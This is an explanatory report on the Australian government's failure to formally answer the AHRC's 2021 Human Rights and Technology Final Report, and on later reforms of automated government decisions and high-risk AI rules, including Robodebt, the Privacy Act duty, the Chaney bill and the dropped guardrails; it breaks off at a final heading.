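# The Australian government's response to the 2021 Human Rights and Technology report, and the report's later influence

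## What did the 2021 report recommend, and did the government ever respond?

In its 2021 *Human Rights and Technology Final Report*, the Australian Human Rights Commission (AHRC), the country's independent national human rights institution, made 38 recommendations on artificial intelligence (AI) and on technology for people with disability. It called for new rights for people affected by AI-assisted decisions, a temporary halt to some uses of facial recognition, and a new public office, the AI Safety Commissioner. The Attorney-General tabled the Final Report in Parliament in May 2021. As of December 2026, the government is not known to have published a formal response stating which recommendations it accepts, rejects or merely notes.

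Edward Santow, then Human Rights Commissioner, led the three-year project behind the report. The *Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* (2018), by Santow, Farthing and colleagues, was an early product, followed by a discussion paper, a national survey, expert roundtables and two national rounds of public consultation. The major partners were a law firm, a legal publisher, a university and the federal Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. The department's support did not commit any minister to the result. In its 2020–21 annual report, the AHRC described its own project's recommendations as "consensus-driven, expertly informed, and achievable".

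### What the AHRC recommended

*Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) groups its 38 recommendations into four parts. Part A is a single recommendation for a national strategy on new technologies. Part B (recommendations 2 to 21) covers AI in decision-making, Part C (22 and 23) the AI Safety Commissioner, and Part D (24 to 38) accessibility for people with disability.

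The central term in Part B is "AI-informed decision". According to *Unpacking the Australian Human Rights Commissions recommendations for AI regulation* (North, 2021), a law firm's note for companies, the definition requires a decision or decision-making process that AI has materially assisted, and the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on an individual. The wording on effects comes from the European Union's data protection law, where refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. The materiality test excludes trivial uses of AI, such as an official typing up a decision in a word processor that runs on AI.

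Farthing and colleagues proposed that before a federal agency used an AI system to make decisions, it should have to carry out a human rights impact assessment with public consultation. The agency would also have to check whether the system automated any discretionary element of the decision and whether legislation authorised it (recommendation 2). It would have to notify people when AI had materially contributed to a decision about them, and tell them how to challenge it (3). Anyone legally entitled to reasons for a decision would still be entitled to them when the agency used AI, and could also demand a technical explanation that an expert could test (6). If the agency could not produce reasons or a technical explanation, it should not use AI to make the decision (5). Recommendation 8 added merits review, in which a tribunal reconsiders a decision and can replace it with the correct or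 preferable one.

These proposals depend on one another. A person who does not know that software assessed their claim has no reason to ask how it did so, and without an explanation they have little to put to a tribunal. The report also recommended an audit of all current or proposed AI-informed decision-making by or on behalf of government agencies (Recommendation 4), which would have shown how much of government the new duties would cover.

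The AHRC asked less of companies. It wanted the government to encourage, but not require, them to do impact assessments. But it also wanted a legal duty for them to notify people (10), a rebuttable presumption that a company is liable for its decisions whether or not it automated them (11), and for courts and regulators to be able to draw an adverse inference when a company's technology prevented it from producing information they had ordered (13).

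The AI Safety Commissioner, an independent office, would give expert advice and guidance, build up the technical skills of existing regulators and monitor trends in AI. Six recommendations in Part B also gave it specific tasks, including the audit, but five of the six allowed another suitable body to do the work instead. Much of Part B could therefore be carried out without the commissioner, but only if the government chose another body.

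### Facial recognition and disability

The AHRC tried to hold AI to the same standards as human decision-makers, except on biometric technology, which identifies people by physical characteristics such as the face. In recommendation 19, it asked federal, state and territory governments for dedicated legislation, and in recommendation 20, for a moratorium until that legislation took effect. The moratorium would have covered decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, and uses that put human rights at high risk, such as policing. The project's discussion paper had already proposed a ban on facial recognition in significant decisions, as iTnews reported in *Human Rights Commission wants moratorium on expanding facial recognition*. The Final Report extended the proposal to other biometric technology.

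Press coverage made the moratorium sound wider than it was. In the AHRC's release, *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021), Santow also spoke of a moratorium on "black box" AI in decisions by corporations and government, and Sadler's *HRC calls for an AI Safety Commissioner* reported it the same way. Only one numbered recommendation, the biometric one, uses the word "moratorium". The nearest equivalent for government is recommendation 5, on decisions that nobody can explain, and for companies it is the adverse inference, which is much weaker than a ban.

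No federal moratorium is known to have followed. Nearly two years after the report was tabled, Biometric Update, in *Australian commission calls for human rights law to curb AI bias*, reported that the government was still promoting a digital identity plan that included facial recognition, and that few regulations governed the technology. Recommendation 21, from the same chapter, was to create a statutory right to sue over serious invasions of privacy. The AHRC's fact sheet *Technology* (2026) lists a statutory tort of this kind among recent advances, but the AHRC did not credit the Final Report with bringing it about.

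Part D contains fifteen of the 38 recommendations and has had the least visible influence on later AI policy. Its main recommendation was a legally binding standard on digital communication technology under the *Disability Discrimination Act 1992* (24). Farthing and colleagues also wanted governments to buy and use only technology that met recognised accessibility standards (25), and free-to-air broadcasters to carry at least 14 hours of audio-described programming a week, rising to 21 (27). Other recommendations covered sign-language interpreters at emergency announcements and cheaper broadband for financially vulnerable people with disability. The prime minister's department left Part D out of its 2022 summary of the Final Report, and the AHRC's own 2026 fact sheet on technology does not cover it. Some of these measures may have advanced through broadcasting or disability policy, but the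 AI policy record does not connect them to the Final Report.

### No duty to reply

Australian law does not appear to have required the government to respond to the report. Section 46 of the *Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986*, in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's November 2022 compilation, requires the minister to table most AHRC reports in each House of Parliament within 15 sitting days of receiving them, but does not mention a reply. The AHRC has given this gap little attention. None of the 12 recommendations in its large reform plan, *Revitalising Australia's commitment to human rights* (2023), would require the government to respond to AHRC reports, although one would have the Attorney-General table the government's responses to individual complaints made to United Nations bodies.

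Parliamentary committees are better placed to get a government response. Gill (2023), writing for the Parliamentary Library, traced the requirement to respond to a Senate resolution of 14 March 1973, which gave the government three months to respond to committee reports. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Tabling Guidelines* (2024) now allow three months for Senate and joint committee reports and six for House of Representatives committee reports. The government must address every recommendation and give reasons for any it does not accept. Twice a year, the presiding officers table lists of outstanding responses. The government replied to the Senate committee on AI under this system in March 2026 (Australian Government, 2026).

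If a Senate committee had written the Final Report, a response would have been due in August 2021, and a public list would have recorded its absence. Even then, the government might not have responded. Gill found that governments regularly missed the deadline, that a 2002 report still had no response, and that ministers appeared to face no consequences. Joint committees fare no better. In December 2025, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, *Australia's human rights report has been quietly buried*, complained that a joint committee's proposal for a national Human Rights Act had gone eighteen months without an answer.

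Governments also respond to reports when no such rule applies, as with the later royal commission into Robodebt, the unlawful automated welfare debt scheme. They have responded to other AHRC reports too. In a Senate estimates exchange that Van published as *Respect@Work Questions*, an official said federal funding to implement the AHRC's report on workplace sexual harassment was A$66.5 million. The AHRC (2022) recorded in its next annual report that the government had committed to all 28 recommendations of a review of parliamentary workplaces. So the lack of a legal requirement to answer the AHRC does not by itself explain the government's silence on the technology report.

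### What the Morrison government did instead

On 18 June 2021, within weeks of the report's tabling, Scott Morrison's Coalition government announced an A$124 million AI Action Plan. North described its purpose as speeding up the development and adoption of AI by supporting the private sector, attracting talent and applying the technology to national problems. For safeguards, the plan relied on the government's voluntary 2019 AI Ethics Principles and a review of the Privacy Act that was already under way. Neither was a response to the AHRC, and the timing makes it unlikely that officials designed the plan as one.

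The closest thing to an official reaction came in March 2022, when the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published an issues paper, *Positioning Australia as a leader in digital economy regulation* (2022). It dealt with AI and automated decision-making (ADM), the use of computer systems to make all or part of a decision. Under the heading "What progress has already been made?" the department gave the Final Report two paragraphs, which cover impact assessments, notice, reasons, merits review, the biometric moratorium and the AI Safety Commissioner accurately enough but omit the audit. The department neither accepted nor rejected any recommendation, and wrote only that it meant to build on earlier reviews without repeating them.

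Elsewhere in the issues paper, the department took a position close to the AHRC's. It wrote that automating a decision does not alter any right of review, and that agencies must be able to explain at least which factors were considered and how. But it presented this as existing administrative law, while the AHRC wanted Parliament to put the point beyond doubt in legislation and add the technical explanation. The department did not address that difference. It was also more positive than the AHRC about biometrics, citing SmartGate, the automated passport check at ten international airports, as a success in both service and security.

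The department then put ten questions to the public. Five were about regulatory barriers to AI or ways of promoting its adoption. One was whether new regulation or guidance was needed to minimise risks, and another was whether automation might harm vulnerable groups. None referred to an AHRC proposal by name. A discussion paper with possible reforms was to follow in the second half of 2022.

According to the consultation page, submissions closed on 20 May 2022, the day before the federal election that brought Anthony Albanese's Labor government to office. New administrative orders followed on 1 June, and on 1 July responsibility for digital economy policy moved from the prime minister's department to the industry department. No copy of the promised 2022 discussion paper is known to exist.

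### The evidence since 2022

In March 2023, just after the AHRC launched its model for a national Human Rights Act, Brookes noted in *National rights law needed to reduce AI risk* that the 2021 report "never received a government response". This is the plainest statement on the question. Biometric Update wrote much the same, in wording close enough to suggest that it was following Brookes, so the two articles probably count as one piece of evidence. Later in 2023, Brookes wrote in *AI Act needed to protect human rights* that the former government had "ignored" the AHRC's research. That is a little strong, since the prime minister's department had read and summarised the research. By then Labor, in office since May 2022, had not responded either.

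As of December 2026, no government response had been found. This finding rests on one reporter's direct statement and on the lack of any reference to a response in the AHRC's 2026 fact sheet, where one would be expected. No known ministerial statement or Senate estimates answer addresses whether the government responded. The AHRC's 2020–21 annual report mentions the report's tabling and a series of 14 webinars, but no reply. The 2026 fact sheet urged the government to implement the recommendations, and still listed a national strategy on emerging technologies and an AI Commissioner among the AHRC's proposals. It allowed that the new AI Safety Institute, a government body, might go some way towards meeting the second.

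No minister is known to have given a reason for not responding. The government had no duty to reply, and a separate review of AI regulation covered much of the same ground. Both the government and the responsible department changed before that review had produced proposals. The Morrison government may have meant to give its views in the 2022 discussion paper and run out of time, but that would not explain the ten months before the issues paper. Another possible explanation is that ministers wanted faster adoption and were reluctant to create new legal duties. The emphasis of the Action Plan and the ten questions is consistent with this, though no document shows a minister considering a recommendation and rejecting it.

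Labor's silence is easier to explain. Under the *Tabling Guidelines*, a change of government is not usually an acceptable reason to remove a committee report from the overdue list, so departments keep receiving reminders about reports that their former ministers left unanswered. The Final Report was not on any such list, so an incoming minister could leave it unanswered without deciding to.

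## How did Robodebt bring back the proposals on automated government decisions?

The Albanese government never responded to the Final Report, but it did respond to the Robodebt royal commission, which made two recommendations similar to the AHRC's proposals on automated government decisions. Three years later, neither had led to a general law on automated decisions. A narrower duty from a separate review of the *Privacy Act 1988* starts on 10 December 2026.

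### How the scheme produced false debts

From 2016, the federal government compared the tax office's income records with the wages people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency. It then used averaged income to raise debts, as the law firm Hall & Wilcox explained in *Automated decision-making*.

For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose the job, and spend the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no other income. Averaging spreads the annual total of A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, including the 13 in which the person truthfully reported earning nothing. The person then appears to have A$13,000 of undeclared income. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the person would appear to owe A$6,500. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on benefits do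 not.

Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, pointed out that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". That matters for the AHRC's proposals because their central term was "AI-informed decision". A law limited to AI would not have covered Robodebt, nor would it cover many other government systems. The Attorney-General's Department wrote in its 2024 consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, that relatively simple rules-based systems deliver most federal automated decision-making.

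### What the royal commission recommended

Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered the royal commission's report on 7 July 2023. In recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider legislating a consistent framework for automation in government services. It said people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review, and departmental websites should disclose the use of automated decision-making (ADM) and explain it in plain language. It also said agencies should make business rules (the instructions a system applies) and algorithms available to independent experts. In recommendation 17.2, Holmes asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit ADM for technical quality, fairness, bias and usability.

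The AHRC had wanted agencies to tell each affected person directly that they used automation, which went further than the Robodebt royal commission's recommendation 17.1. Under that recommendation, a person with an unexpected debt would have to visit the department's website to find out that it used automation.

Neither recommendation mentions reasons for decisions, but according to the Attorney-General's Department, Holmes wrote elsewhere in her report that people should know or understand the reasons behind automated decisions. The AHRC had included this in its recommendations.

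Under the AHRC's proposal, an affected person had to ask for the technical explanation, while Holmes wanted the rules and algorithms made available whether or not anyone had complained. Holmes's approach has an advantage for a fault like income averaging, because an expert who read the rule once could have seen the error in every case it applied to. But it would not necessarily tell a person how the system had handled their own claim.

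The AHRC asked specifically for merits review, while recommendation 17.1 leaves the kind of review open. Holmes went further than the AHRC on audit. The AHRC's audit could have been a single exercise, whereas recommendation 17.2 is for a body with continuing powers and covers all automation.

The overlap does not prove that the royal commission drew on the Final Report. Holmes's list of recommendations does not cite it, though the body of the royal commission's report might. A submission from Monash University's law faculty is one possible indirect link. It proposed an "AI Safety Commissioner" to oversee automated decisions, the same name the AHRC had given the office it proposed in 2021. Monash University announced in *Monash experts* (2023) that the royal commission had drawn on the submission. But the claim of influence is the university's own, and Holmes recommended neither the title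 nor a body limited to AI.

### What the government accepted

The government published its formal response in November 2023. In *Government Response* (2023), the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recorded recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 as "accepts", the stronger of its two labels. The other label, "accepts in principle", meant that the government supported the aim but had another way of achieving it or needed to think further.

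Holmes had asked the government only to "consider" a framework and a body, so it could accept both recommendations without creating either. It went further on the framework, saying in the introduction to its response that it "has committed to developing" one. On the body, it promised "appropriate oversight" and repeated that it would consider the options.

Holmes had also asked for business rules and algorithms to be available to experts. The government undertook to consider transparency about how automated processes operate, "to enable independent scrutiny", but did not mention rules or algorithms. It did offer individuals a right, not included in 17.1, to request meaningful information about how automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects are made. This right came from its response to the Privacy Act review.

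In *Robodebt ruins*, Brookes reported that the government had then set aside more than A$10 million for the legal framework and for restoring the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body on government decision-making that the Coalition had abolished.

### The 2024 consultation

A year after the response, the Attorney-General's Department asked the public what the framework should contain. It had found 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorised automated decision-making. The earliest it mentioned dated from 2001. Some only allowed an agency to use a computer program, while others added safeguards.

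The department's options covered almost everything the AHRC had asked for. They included risk assessments before a system starts, regular audits, written notice to affected people, referral of difficult cases to a human, and a power for officials to replace a computer's decision with their own. For merits review, people could have a right to both internal and external review of every automated decision, or a right to external review alone. A third model would allow external review only where the same decision by a human would already be open to it, which would add nothing to existing rights.

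It was more doubtful about some other proposals. Notifying people of every minor decision could cause "notification fatigue". A new duty to give reasons might duplicate existing rights under administrative law, and publishing business rules in full could help fraudsters or expose trade secrets.

The consultation paper also cites the AHRC's Final Report in a footnote, using recommendation 8 to support human intervention in automated decisions. The link is slight, and it is odd because recommendation 8 is about merits review, yet the department did not cite it when discussing merits review. The department singled out a 2004 report by the Administrative Review Council and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to ADM as earlier work that would inform the framework, but not the Final Report.

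The consultation ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. The department spoke to 46 stakeholders and received more than 40 submissions and 20 responses to a short survey, according to its consultation page, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). Two of the academic submissions came from supporters of reform. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney argued in *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025) that both policy and law had to change for automated decision-making to operate lawfully and accountably. The ADM+S Centre, which researches automated decisions, objected in *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025) that the department had concentrated on legislation and neglected enforcement and accountability.

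In August 2025 the department was still "considering the development of" a framework, according to its summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). It committed to using the consultation feedback to implement recommendation 17.1. It had already put off recommendation 17.2, writing in the consultation paper that work on the framework would inform the government's thinking about a monitoring body.

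The latest official step came in July 2026, when the government included a framework for ADM in federal agencies, led by the Attorney-General, among its AI safety priorities. According to Pollock (2026), in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, the aim is to make decisions fair, accurate and transparent. That aim is close to what the government promised in 2023. No draft bill or date for one is known.

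### The Privacy Act duty

The duty that starts on 10 December 2026 applies to companies as well as government. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, set out its terms in *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). Three conditions must hold:

- An organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
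- One could reasonably expect the decision to significantly affect an individual's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information about that individual.

The organisation's privacy policy must then state what kinds of personal information such programs use, what kinds of decisions they make alone, and what kinds they substantially and directly contribute to. This requirement applies to federal agencies, organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million, and some others.

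This improves on the AHRC's wording in one respect, because "computer program" includes fixed rules as well as machine learning, so the duty would probably have covered Robodebt. The duty can also apply where a person makes the final decision, as HopgoodGanim Lawyers noted in *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*.

But the duty requires only general disclosure. Had it existed in 2016, the welfare agency could have met it with a few lines in its privacy policy about using income data in debt decisions. The agency would not have had to describe income averaging or tell anyone that a program had worked out their debt. The OAIC acknowledged that the duty does not require agencies to notify individuals or give people a right to request information or contest a decision. It contrasted this with a Western Australian law that took effect on 1 July 2026. Organisations covered by that law must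 notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use ADM, and let people ask for human intervention.

The Attorney-General's Department had already written in 2024 that people might not know about automated decision-making even when the information was public, because they do not usually look for it in legislation or on government websites. Disclosure in a privacy policy has the same problem. The government had promised a right to request information in 2023, which might have helped, but the department left it for later privacy reforms.

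Agencies' record under an older publication duty is not encouraging. In October 2025 the OAIC checked whether 23 agencies with legal authority to use ADM disclosed its use in the operational information they must publish under freedom of information law. Four of them (17 per cent) did. Outside sources suggested that another two were probably using ADM without disclosing it, and the regulator could not tell whether the remaining 17 used it. Outsiders could therefore find out little, though the figures do not show that most agencies were hiding something, since some of the 17 may not use ADM at all. On 30 September the regulator released material to help organisations comply with the new duty, *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

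### Aged care, disability and welfare penalties

Agencies kept automating decisions while the framework was being prepared. The sharpest dispute has been over home support for older Australians. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that an automated tool made the final decisions on aged care support packages for most of a year. Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, said that officials could not override the tool's results even when they believed they were wrong, and that some people had lost support while their condition was getting worse. Patricia Sparrow, head of the advocacy group COTA Australia, said older people had been "carrying the risk" of a system without proper oversight.

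Critics argued that review did not solve the problem. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) stated that a reviewer, even at the Administrative Review Tribunal, could only order another assessment, after which the system would decide again. If so, the tribunal could not substitute a better decision, which is the power that makes merits review useful. The evidence for this is thin, because the piece shares much of its wording with Chaney's own *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) and the two probably amount to one account.

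The government eventually gave way in part. Chaney, in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), wrote that a Senate revolt forced the change, after complaints had accumulated and the Ombudsman had opened an investigation. By this account, officials can now correct "clearly incorrect" results, but only in aged care. The Attorney-General's Department had listed a power to substitute decisions among its options in November 2024, about a year before the tool came into use.

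Critics and the government disagree about automation in disability support. Chaney told Parliament that the government was introducing automated tools to determine people's eligibility for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), and then their level of support. Ross Joyce, of the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations, told Wright that members worried about how standardised assessments and ADM would affect access. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that an NDIS bill passed in August 2026 amid government denials about automation and about the role of the data company Palantir. Outsiders cannot easily check either account because there is no public register of systems.

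In a third case, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations confirmed in October 2026 that some of the most severe automated welfare penalties for jobseekers would resume. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department said it was putting in place "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training". Advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

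More rights for individuals might not be enough in a case like Robodebt. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argued that the reforms that followed protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of harm from automated decision-making. Notice and review, which are central to the AHRC's scheme, help most when the person affected has the time and confidence to challenge a decision. An audit does not depend on either, which is one reason to consider the delay over recommendation 17.2 at least as serious as the delay over 17.1.

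### The Chaney bill

On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced a private member's bill, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, to implement both recommendations. It grew out of a policy paper and a consultation with more than 760 of her constituents. More than 80 per cent of those surveyed were uncomfortable with government using automated systems to make decisions about them, but the survey covered only one electorate, so the figure cannot be taken as national.

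The bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements and require a risk assessment before they automate anything it covers, according to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The AHRC's recommendation 2 had dealt with both subjects. The table compares the AHRC's other main proposals on government decisions with existing federal law and the bill.

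| | Final Report, 2021 | Federal law, December 2026 | Chaney bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Agency tells each affected person | General disclosure in privacy policies from 10 December | Agency tells each affected person |
| Reasons | Existing rights continue; no AI where an agency cannot give reasons | Existing rights under administrative law | Meaningful explanation of automated decisions |
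| Technical explanation | On request, in a form an expert can test | No general right | No separate right in the summary |
| Merits review | Right to review by a tribunal | Depends on the law behind each decision | Keeps existing avenues; officials can override high-risk systems |
| Audit | Audit of current and proposed AI-informed decision-making | No dedicated ADM auditor | Public register; Ombudsman reviews and audits systems |

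The bill is much closer to the Final Report than current law is, and its Ombudsman audits would also implement 17.2. But Chaney has presented it as a response to Robodebt and did not credit the AHRC when announcing it. Chaney promised "a fast, genuine right to review", while OPAX's summary refers only to preserving existing avenues of review.

The government is not known to have taken a public position on the bill. Its own plan is the framework it announced in July. Chaney told Parliament that the government had accepted recommendations to introduce a legal framework and establish a monitoring body, but had implemented neither. That is fair on the framework, but the government had promised only to consider a monitoring body. Wright understated the government's position by reporting that there was still no commitment to safeguards, since the July announcement was a commitment of a kind.

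Chaney's second reading speech on 7 September is the last stage OPAX records for the bill. The site lists five other bills Chaney has sponsored since 2023. Four have dropped off the House's agenda, and the fifth, on gambling advertising, is still pending.

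## What happened to the plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI?

In September 2024 the Albanese government proposed ten legal duties, which it called mandatory guardrails, for organisations that develop or use high-risk AI. Fifteen months later it dropped them and decided to rely on existing laws instead. Since July 2026 it has been preparing mandatory AI standards for large data centres and for companies that train the most powerful models. Unlike the guardrails, these standards would not apply to an employer that used AI to reject job applicants.

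### The 2023 consultation

The guardrails grew out of a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. The government consulted on it between 1 June and 4 August 2023 to find out whether Australia had the right governance arrangements for AI. The government favoured a risk-based approach, in which stricter duties apply to systems that could cause more harm. It suggested a concept of high risk focused on impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", and gave surgical robots and self-driving cars as examples. An unfair decision about one person's loan fits that description poorly, although it is clearly what the AHRC had called an AI-informed decision.

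The AHRC replied on 26 July with *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It cited the Final Report in its introduction and covered many of the same subjects, including an AI safety commissioner, a right to reasons, facial recognition and human rights impact assessments. It supported both an AI-specific Act and reform of existing laws.

The AHRC's discussion of privacy helps explain why it wanted stronger law. It argued that consent does not protect people well, because they keep using services they distrust when there are few alternatives and the company sets the terms. It cited a 2020 survey in which 76 per cent of respondents thought it unfair for companies to use personal information to make predictions about them. It therefore asked the government to consider privacy rules that did not leave individuals with the main burden of protecting their own data. The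 models it described included a duty of care on businesses, similar to fiduciary duties in finance, and powers for regulators to stop or limit obviously harmful uses of data.

The government published its first conclusions in January 2024, in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. Respondents broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough for systems that could cause harm. Industry groups preferred strengthening existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new ones. Respondents identified at least ten legal frameworks that might need updating. Some wanted to ban social scoring or real-time, wide-scale facial recognition.

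The government promised to "consider mandatory safeguards" for AI in legitimate but high-risk settings, by either amending existing laws or creating a new one. This did not commit it to legislate, and neither did its promise about the monitoring body in the Robodebt royal commission's recommendation 17.2. In the meantime, it began work on a voluntary safety standard and appointed a temporary expert group.

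### What counted as high-risk

The detailed plan came in September 2024. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed that organisations judge a system by its intended and foreseeable uses. They would have to consider the risk of harm to:

- an individual's human rights
- an individual's physical or mental health or safety
- an individual's legal position, or something similarly significant, including through defamation
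- groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

They would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm might be. This was much closer to the AHRC's approach than the 2023 wording. Because Australia has no federal human rights charter, the department tied the first item to existing domestic law and the country's obligations under international treaties. An interference with a right could still be justified if it was proportionate to a legitimate aim.

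The reference to legal or similarly significant effects also resembles the AHRC's definition of an AI-informed decision, but this is poor evidence that one Australian body borrowed from the other. The department attributed its approach to the European Union's data protection law, which is also the source of the AHRC's wording.

The department preferred principles to a fixed list of uses, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, because a list might include harmless systems. But under principles, organisations would have to classify their own products, and they would have a reason to choose the lower category. Some respondents had warned in 2023 that organisations would underestimate risk if they assessed it themselves.

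The department treated general-purpose models, which people can use or adapt for many different tasks, as a separate category. Nobody can list all their uses in advance, so it proposed applying the guardrails to every such model. It also asked whether a narrower test would be better, such as a threshold for computing power. The AHRC's 2021 scheme had no real equivalent, because its main duties arose from decisions about people, and a language model makes no such decision until someone uses it for that purpose.

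### The ten guardrails

The guardrails would have divided responsibility between developers, who build or adapt AI, and deployers, who use it to provide a product or service. The department said it had drawn on the EU's AI Act and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The table groups the guardrails by function and compares them with the AHRC's proposals.

| Function | Guardrails | Models the department named | Nearest proposal in the Final Report |
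|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. Publish an accountability process<br>2. Identify and reduce risks | EU and Canadian rules; international standards | Human rights impact assessments |
| Data and testing | 3. Manage data quality, origin and security<br>4. Test before release and monitor afterwards | EU rules; international standards | No close match |
| People | 5. Keep meaningful human oversight<br>6. Tell people about AI decisions, interactions and content<br>7. Let affected people challenge uses or outcomes | EU and Canadian rules for 6; none for 5 or 7 | Notice of AI-informed decisions; merits review of government decisions |
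| Information and proof | 8. Share information between developers and deployers<br>9. Keep records for outside assessment<br>10. Assess and certify compliance | EU, Canadian and US rules | Adverse inference against companies that cannot produce information |

The closest matches are guardrails 6 and 7. For guardrail 6, the department pointed to the EU and Canada. It named no foreign model for guardrail 7, which makes the AHRC's influence more plausible there, but a right to contest AI decisions was already a familiar idea. It was one of the five principles in the British government's 2023 white paper on AI, which the department summarised elsewhere.

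Three of the department's 112 footnotes cite the AHRC's 2023 submission, and none cites the Final Report. All three support points about bias or unequal treatment rather than the design of a guardrail. Officials had plainly read the AHRC's later work on the harms of AI, but they credited the remedies to other sources.

### How the guardrails would have applied to a hiring tool

The department's examples included a CV scanner that determines whether someone is suitable for a job. It would be high-risk because it could affect a person's access to work and discriminate against certain groups. Software that filled in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be high-risk.

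Suppose a software company sells such a scanner to a retailer. As the developer, the company would have to check its training data for bias, test the tool and complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. It would also have to explain the tool's limits to the retailer. Amazon had to abandon a recruitment program that favoured men. A developer that compared results for men and women might find a similar fault before it affected any applicants.

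The retailer, as the deployer, would have to tell applicants that it used AI and give the staff overseeing the tool the skills to question its results. It would need a complaints process that gave rejected applicants enough information to challenge the decision meaningfully. If it found a serious fault, it would have to tell the developer, which could then correct the product for other employers.

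An applicant whose complaint failed would still have to rely on existing law, for example by bringing a discrimination claim. At that point the AHRC's proposals would have been more useful than the guardrails, which were better suited to preventing discrimination. Recommendation 11 would have presumed the retailer liable for its decision, and recommendation 13 would have let a court hold missing information against it.

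### Three ways to legislate

The department left open how to turn the guardrails into law. One option was to amend existing laws one at a time, which would suit businesses and regulators that already knew them. But many of those laws apply only to organisations that use AI. In the hiring example, the new duties might fall on the retailer but not on the software company.

A framework law would put the definitions and guardrails in one statute. They would take effect only when other laws referred to them, and existing regulators would enforce them. The definitions would be consistent, but any gaps in the regulators' powers would remain.

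A single AI Act would apply directly to developers and deployers across the economy, under an independent regulator, which could be a new body or an existing one with wider powers. Where another law already set an equal or higher standard, that law could take precedence. The Canadian bill used this method to exclude medical devices.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources did not choose between these routes, though it considered an Act better for coverage and consistency. It warned that amending laws separately would probably lead to "regulatory siloes". In November, a select committee of the Australian Senate (2024) recommended dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk uses of AI.

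### The argument over an AI Act

Supporters of an Act mainly argued that existing laws mostly deal with harm after it has happened, and that they often do not cover the developer, who may be the only party able to fix the fault. An affected person may also struggle to prove a claim when nobody can trace how the system reached its result. The AHRC's argument about privacy also applies here, since people cannot easily protect themselves from a system they did not choose and cannot inspect.

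Opponents worried that the rules would duplicate existing law. Banks and hospitals, for example, already have extensive legal duties, and a second set could add cost without making anyone safer. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, made a similar argument in its August 2025 interim report on data and digital technology. It wanted the government to pause the mandatory guardrails until it had finished reviewing the gaps in existing law. It supported AI-specific rules only where neither existing laws nor new technology-neutral ones could deal with the harm. It also proposed letting firms meet their privacy obligations through outcomes-based criteria, in a passage quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2025).

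The department had anticipated part of this objection. To avoid duplication, it proposed that the new rules would not apply where existing laws already did the job. It also thought separate reforms could be slower, because each agency would have to find the gaps in its own laws and seek amendments. Some regulators might lack the money or technical skill, or have other priorities.

The Productivity Commission's criticism of the evidence had some merit, because the department had described several kinds of gap without going through the statutes to show where each one lay. The government had set aside A$4.2 million in the 2024–25 budget for work on existing laws, including reviews of health care, consumer and copyright law. It was reasonable to wait for the results, but that was a weaker reason to leave developers without preventive duties indefinitely, because it was already clear that existing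 laws had limited reach.

The international argument for the guardrails also weakened. The department had wanted rules that matched those of comparable countries, partly to reduce costs for exporters. The EU's Act remained, but in January 2025 the Canadian bill lapsed when Canada's Parliament was prorogued, and President Trump revoked the US executive order that the department had used as a model for disclosing large training runs.

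### The National AI Plan

The government settled the matter on 2 December 2025, when it released its *National AI Plan* (2025). The plan's three goals were to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. It relied on existing laws and left out the ten guardrails. This approach was similar to the department's option of amending laws sector by sector, but the government did not commit to writing the guardrails into those laws.

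In the foreword, the government promised to protect workplace rights and to bring unions and business together on issues such as AI skills and training. These promises could help employees whose managers introduce AI, but they give no new legal protection to job applicants whom a CV scanner rejects.

The Australian Government did not respond to the Senate committee until 2026, more than a year after the three-month deadline. By then it had adopted the plan and chosen to manage without the Act that the committee had recommended. It presented the plan as a "coordinated, whole-of-system approach across government and industry".

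### The turn to national standards

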